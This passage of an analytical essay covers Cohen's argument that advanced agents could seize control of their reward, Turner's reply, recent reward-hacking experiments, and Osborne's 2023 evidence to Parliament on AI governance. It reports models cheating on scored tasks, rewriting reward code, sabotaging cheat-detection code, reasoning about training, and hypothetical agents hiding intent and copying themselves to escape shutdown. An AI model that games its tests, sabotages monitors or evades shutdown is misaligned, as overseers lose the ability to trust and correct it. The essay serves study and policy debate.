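In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed why this may not restrain an advanced agent. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a harmful action. An agent that is certain to take it incurs a one-time penalty of log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A limit on the penalty that is loose enough for the agent to be useful over its lifetime could easily allow that.

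They proved that such openings will keep arising for an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every theory of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Because the event has never happened, past data cannot count against the second theory, just as it cannot count against the proximal model. The second theory is also only slightly more complicated than the first, so the imitator cannot dismiss it. More training data helps extremely slowly, because it only makes simple, unprecedented events harder to find.

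They also trained an agent on reward while keeping it close to Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They called the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, instead of spreading its probability over everything it cannot exclude. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, so they could not test it.

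### Whether the agent would want reward

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an advanced agent will try to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training on reward will not usually produce such an agent, an idea he developed in conversations with Quintin Pope. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The training program uses reward to determine what to strengthen in the network, and the network need not treat reward as a goal.

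Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, which was mostly recognising rubbish and moving it. The robot may later become clever enough to understand the button, but by then its habits and aims concern rubbish. It has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

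Turner argued that training for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

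Cohen's main reply, in his essay, was about unfamiliar tasks. An agent that has to play one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, can do well only by using the early attempts to find out what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. That amounts to deliberately maximising reward, and Cohen expected an agent that had learned this strategy in games to try it elsewhere. He also thought people were a poor comparison, because they have innate drives such as sexual attraction, which many feel before any experience could have rewarded it. If people do not learn all their goals from reward, their lack of interest in stimulating their own brains is weak evidence about how an agent that does would behave. He said in the podcast that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, whereas a training program can also test an agent in imagined situations.

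Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Cohen's shows that agents that must discover what to do while they work will have to treat a reward signal as evidence about their goal. It does not show that they will value the signal above everything else, since a person playing a new game can pay close attention to the score and still care more about other things.

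Cohen also conceded in his essay that an agent that no longer receives reward, and knows it, cannot test the two models, because no future reward will distinguish them. Its best plan is to satisfy both by putting a card marked 1 in front of the camera and improving the world. A language model that gets reward during training and none in use is in much the same position. But Cohen expected developers of advanced agents to want systems that keep learning, which would bring the problem back.

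### What recent models have done

Reward hacking is now common, but it does not settle whether models seek reward. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, about 30%, at AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Asked to speed up a program, for example, it found the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that. On a larger set of software tasks, where it usually could not see the scoring code, it cheated in less than 1% of attempts. Copying the answer looks a lot like holding up the card, but a model trying only to complete the task by any available means would do the same, so the result does not distinguish Cohen's view from Turner's.

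In an earlier and more direct test in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This result favours Turner's view, although the model was much weaker than those of 2026.

In another experiment, published in November 2025, Anthropic's researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12% of trials, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so reward alone did not determine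 how the model turned out, which is close to what Turner had argued.

OpenAI also found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, one model sometimes did elaborate "metagaming", or reasoning about the test or training process and what it rewards. A model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying every instruction. This directly supports the assumption that advanced agents form hypotheses about where reward comes from, although the hypotheses were not always good.

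Højmark and Newman (2026) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they describe transcripts from standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. The test scenarios did not mention training, and nobody had prompted the model to think about it. Even so, it occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could protect those goals in the same way.

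Their finding supports parts of both arguments. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during training. If so, training on reward can produce an interest in reward. But a model that avoids an action because of how training would change it is behaving like Turner's robot, which leaves the button alone. However, GLM-5.3 broke instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

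Turner has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, but language models are trained on text about it before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. Researchers may soon be able to measure this better. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups.

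The recent evidence mainly concerns one of the six assumptions, that agents form hypotheses about their reward. The cheating results also suggest that models have no overwhelming bias against shortcuts, at least when they can see the scoring code. None of these experiments gave a model a long-term stake in its reward and an easy way to find out whether the distal or the proximal model was true. They also did not test whether an agent could gain lasting control of its reward and defeat the people who tried to stop it. Cohen would not expect weaker agents to try, because an agent that expected people to switch it off would gain nothing by revealing itself. His argument is therefore hard to test before agents are capable enough to succeed, and the good behaviour of today's models is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

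### Cohen's 35%

In the essay, Cohen put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at more than 35%. The estimate is his alone, and neither Osborne nor Hutter signed it. He listed the ways in which humanity might survive and gave each what he considered a generous probability:

| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A smaller group stops everyone else, without using dangerously advanced AI | 15% |
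| A smaller group stops everyone else, using a safe version of such AI | 13% |
| Almost nobody builds dangerous agents carelessly, even though they legally could | 3% |
| Careless developers build advanced agents, but at least one of the six assumptions always fails | 10% |

These add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% risk. Adding them was also generous, since it treats the routes as mutually exclusive.

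The total is very sensitive to the last row, where Turner's objection belongs. Cohen thought the objection too weak for readers to treat as one side of a balanced dispute. Someone who found it fairly persuasive might put that row at 40%, which would lower the risk from 39% to 9%. Such a reader might also doubt that the routes are as separate as the sum implies, which would push the risk back up. The experiments so far don't justify Cohen's confidence that the assumptions will hold, but 9% would still be an extraordinary risk for a technology that companies are racing to build.

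## What Osborne told Parliament and what she asks of governments

Osborne has endorsed Cohen's warning about extinction risk but, unlike him, has not published an estimate of it. On 25 January 2023 they were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI governance. Cohen did most of the talking about extinction, and Osborne covered nearly everything else, from bias to medical diagnosis.

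### Two stories about dogs

Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at almost any task, "could kill everyone". He explained the argument about reward intervention by comparing training on reward to training a dog with treats, which works until the dog finds the treat cupboard. A bear in the woods, he said, would probably take the treats by force.

Osborne answered a question about bias with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908. The dog got a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and soon it was rescuing children every other day because it was pushing them in. She said AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want."

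The two dogs illustrate different problems. The Parisians wanted children to be safe, but they gave the dog steak for rescues. If they had given it steak for each day no child fell in, it would have had no reason to push anyone. A better rule for giving treats would not fix the problem with Cohen's dog, which gets its treats without the owner.

After Cohen's warning and his exchange with a sceptical MP, Osborne said she wanted to endorse everything Cohen had said. Aaron Bell, another MP, later asked her how realistic the "bleak vision" was. She said it was realistic because developers are trying to reproduce the quality that let humans transform the earth. If they succeed, she said, the technology will threaten people as much as people have threatened other species, such as the dodo.

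Osborne said that AI at least as capable as humans might arrive this century but was not an immediate prospect. ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60.

### What the press did with the evidence

Several reports mixed up the two witnesses. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* appears to attribute to Osborne Cohen's remark that machines could become good at "outfoxing us geopolitically". The same article quotes her as saying flatly that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. She had said that *if* people came to understand advanced AI as comparably dangerous, they could perhaps govern it similarly. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* credited the call for nuclear-style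 regulation to Cohen, who had not mentioned nuclear weapons.

Mumby (2023), in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee*, a report for Osborne's college, attributed the treat cupboard example to her. Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the university's student newspaper, attributed the phrase "kill everyone" to the researchers jointly. It also placed her complaint about a "human dummy" rubber-stamping an AI's decisions in a passage about military drones, though she had been talking about people who might add a token human supervisor to escape the rules on AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* mostly distinguished between the speakers.

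Because Osborne endorsed Cohen's warning, the reports that attributed it to both of them were right about the substance. The Independent's errors are more serious. Osborne's endorsement does not cover Cohen's remark about geopolitics, because he made it afterwards. Dropping the "if" also removed the main condition in her argument, that governments would first have to agree on how dangerous AI is.

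### Regulating uses or regulating algorithms

Osborne told the committee that a single definition of AI was unlikely to emerge because the field includes so many kinds of algorithm. She wanted governments to judge each application on its merits, under broad principles that countries would ideally share. She also separated normative questions about what people should use AI for from technical ones, such as how explainable a system should be or how well it should resist attack. Parole raises both kinds, since governments must decide whether software should influence a prisoner's release and how to check that software for bias. Osborne did not rule out this use, but she wanted a human to supervise the decisions and an explanation for each one.

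She gave facial recognition by the police as an example of a use to forbid, saying it "should just be outlawed". When Graham Stringer and the chair, Greg Clark, asked why, she replied that perhaps she had gone too far and that a ban was at least worth considering. Her reason was that bias is very hard to remove from AI. This technical reason would support a ban only until engineers solved the problem. To justify a permanent ban, she would have needed a normative argument, for instance that the police should not be able to track everyone who walks down a street.

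Dawn Butler raised a case in which American police had jailed a black man for a week over a robbery in a place he had never visited. Osborne called that kind of policing a "no-go area" for AI. She said Mind Foundry's work for the Scottish police was limited to lower-level tasks such as picking out relevant details in case reports. She also opposed using AI for medical diagnosis straight away and thought it would help the health service more with paperwork.

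Cohen wanted narrower rules that would apply only to "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world." He thought "AI" was the wrong concept for a law. His definition would exempt programs that only make predictions, agents whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead, and chess programs whose designers supplied the rules, since these don't have to learn how their world works. Systems that imitate people would also remain legal. Cohen wanted the rules to cover how developers design the training algorithm, because he doubted that regulators could determine a finished neural network's goals.

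Rules about applications would deal well with a biased parole tool, but they would come too late if an agent escaped control in the laboratory, before anyone had applied it. Cohen's rule could catch that agent, but it would be much more expensive now than in 2023, when he could promise that safer algorithms would still bring enormous economic benefits. Companies now use reward to train general-purpose agents for long tasks, so his definition might cover some of their main products. A government could adopt both kinds of rule, and Osborne's endorsement of Cohen suggests that she would not object.

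### Corporate power

In her 2023 interview with Computer Weekly, Osborne was more concerned with who controls AI. She said technology companies had spent a decade hiring researchers away from universities, and the field had come to depend on huge datasets, computing power and skilled engineers, which few organisations outside the industry have. She wanted governments to give public institutions more computing power and to limit what companies can patent. She also suggested data trusts, a different model of ownership for the information companies gather about the public.

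She thought corporations offered a preview of advanced AI. A corporation can process more information than any one person and tends to pursue a narrow goal, such as shareholder value, at the expense of others. Her example was Volkswagen, which illegally used software to get its diesel cars through regulatory tests. She asked how much more harm a more capable AI might do if people organised in a company can do this.

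Osborne's remedies for corporate power may conflict with her wish to stop a race. Cheaper computing and weaker patents would let more groups build advanced AI, so any agreement to hold back would have to cover more of them. Public laboratories might be under less pressure to release products early, but she says governments are racing too.

### The race and the nuclear precedent

Osborne thinks competition makes the danger more urgent because it rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. She told the MPs that Google, under pressure from OpenAI, had publicly said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools. She also saw a race between the United States and China, and when Clark asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor, she said it was literal, since AI can control drones and interpret satellite images. (The company she co-founded now appears to sell mainly to the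 military.) She asked governments to rule out these races as soon as possible, try to gain time, and adopt the precautionary principle, which means acting before there is proof of harm. She did not ask them to abandon AI, which she told Computer Weekly was essential for meeting many of this century's challenges.

Cohen thought an agreement was possible. He asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone. If all governments understood this, he said, none would race to press it.

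The difficulty is that nobody knows what this button does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values dominance at 10 and human extinction at minus 1,000. It would never press a button that was certain to kill everyone. If it thought the chance of death was p, the expected value of pressing would be:

10(1 − p) − 1,000p

This is positive whenever p is below about 1%. A government that put the risk at 0.5% would press the button, and one that put it at 5% would not. The second government might still join the race if it expected the first to press anyway, because staying out would expose it to the danger with no chance of the prize. So Cohen's argument depends on governments agreeing that the risk is high and trusting each other to act on it.

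Osborne cited the regulation of nuclear weapons as a reason for hope. Like AI, she said, nuclear weapons would give a strategic advantage to anyone who could use them successfully, yet countries had been "pretty good" at regulating their use for several decades.

Her precedent concerns the *use* of nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them and can keep them in storage, whereas an agent of the kind Cohen describes would be dangerous as soon as somebody ran it. A closer comparison is with attempts to stop countries acquiring nuclear weapons, which have a more mixed record. AI is also harder for inspectors to monitor than enriched uranium, because anyone can copy software and the same system may serve a hospital and an army. Training the most advanced systems, however, takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

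### The sceptics

Stephen Metcalfe, the MP who had pressed Cohen before Osborne's endorsement, asked why people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen answered that a much cleverer system would avoid raising alarm while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked whether regulators could at least check that a system behaves predictably. Cohen said that this might work in some settings, but that testing a system would do little to rule out a catastrophe. If Cohen is right, a good test result should not reassure Metcalfe, but it is then hard to see what evidence could change Cohen's mind.

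In May 2023 AI researchers and public figures signed a short statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several British academics objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Nello Cristianini, of the University of Bath, said that the signatories had not described a single scenario that could kill eight billion people, and that the burden was on them to do so. This is a reasonable demand, and Cohen and Osborne had partly met it. Cohen had explained why an agent might seize power, and Osborne had described an AI that talks a laboratory worker into releasing a virus, though both accounts explain how a disaster might start better than how it would kill everyone.

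Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat and thought the subject distracted people from inaccurate and biased systems already in use. Mhairi Aitken, of the Alan Turing Institute, suspected that large technology companies were encouraging the distraction. Neither criticism fits Osborne well, because she spent much of the hearing on bias and wanted governments to weaken those companies.

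Others took the risk more seriously. Martyn Thomas, of Gresham College, asked readers to imagine many superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. He argued that it is prudent to treat them as a threat unless someone can prove that they could not eliminate humanity. This is close to Osborne's case for precaution, except that Thomas thought nothing could prevent the danger. Tony Cohn, of Leeds, was reassured that humans set an AI system's goals, although humans had also set the Paris dog's goal by rewarding it. Cohn still thought it was time to start planning regulation for much more powerful systems.

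Osborne's dodo comparison faces a more basic objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming rivals to humanity. Osborne's comparison assumes a rival, since dodos died out because another species arrived with purposes of its own. Her comparison with corporations is easier to defend because it requires only a system that pursues a narrow goal inside existing institutions.

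### What the committee concluded

The committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published two reports. The first, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), quoted Osborne on the limits of current systems and the case for shared international principles. It also recorded her belief that predictions of extinction could come true, but linked it to the warnings of May 2023, although she had given her evidence four months earlier.

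Alongside her evidence, the committee reported doubts about the nuclear comparison. Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had. The committee also noted that an inspection system for AI, like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would be a serious diplomatic and technical challenge. It wanted a new AI law and an international summit, but was "unconvinced" that a pause in AI development was workable.

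*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the final report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, moved further from Osborne's position. The MPs doubted that a global regime for AI was either realistic or desirable. They accepted the government's view that existential risk was "high impact but low probability". A government that believes this could still decide to race, as the button example shows. The committee wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and left the risk of extinction mainly to the national security services. It also recommended that regulators focus on testing what AI systems produce, since nobody can fully explain the workings of many such systems. Cohen had told the committee that such tests would do little to rule out a catastrophe.

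Osborne had more success in arguing that AI should be governed by application, though she may not have been the reason. Two months after the hearing, the government published its own plan to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators, and the committee called that a sensible place to start. The MPs also said that governments should discuss their response internationally if the existential risk came to look more acute.

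### Agreement and measurement in 2026

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. By the autumn of 2026, a number of researchers and company leaders in the industry thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development.

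Governments had already taken a small step towards the kind of agreement Osborne wanted. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recorded in its final report that 27 countries had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds for risk from the most advanced AI. The committee also noted that China, one of the two main rivals Osborne had named, had joined talks on AI safety, but it saw no international standard on regulation emerging.

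A threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell when a system has crossed it, but Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass regulators' emissions tests.

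The measurement tools that Osborne and Barez called for in September 2026 therefore matter to her older proposal. Governments that disagree about the risk need evidence that could bring their estimates closer together, and they can't limit dangerous systems by treaty without a way to recognise them. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, are more doubtful about measurement. They argue that current oversight relies on benchmarks, which fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and that governments should govern through inquiry. Osborne's view may be close to theirs, since she has proposed replacing fixed tests with a running series of experiments.

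Better tools could take years to develop. Under the precautionary principle that Osborne urged in 2023, governments should slow the race without waiting for them, because not knowing how dangerous a system is would itself be a reason to go slowly. The committee took nearly the opposite view in 2024, treating the lack of clear evidence as a reason to focus on present harms.
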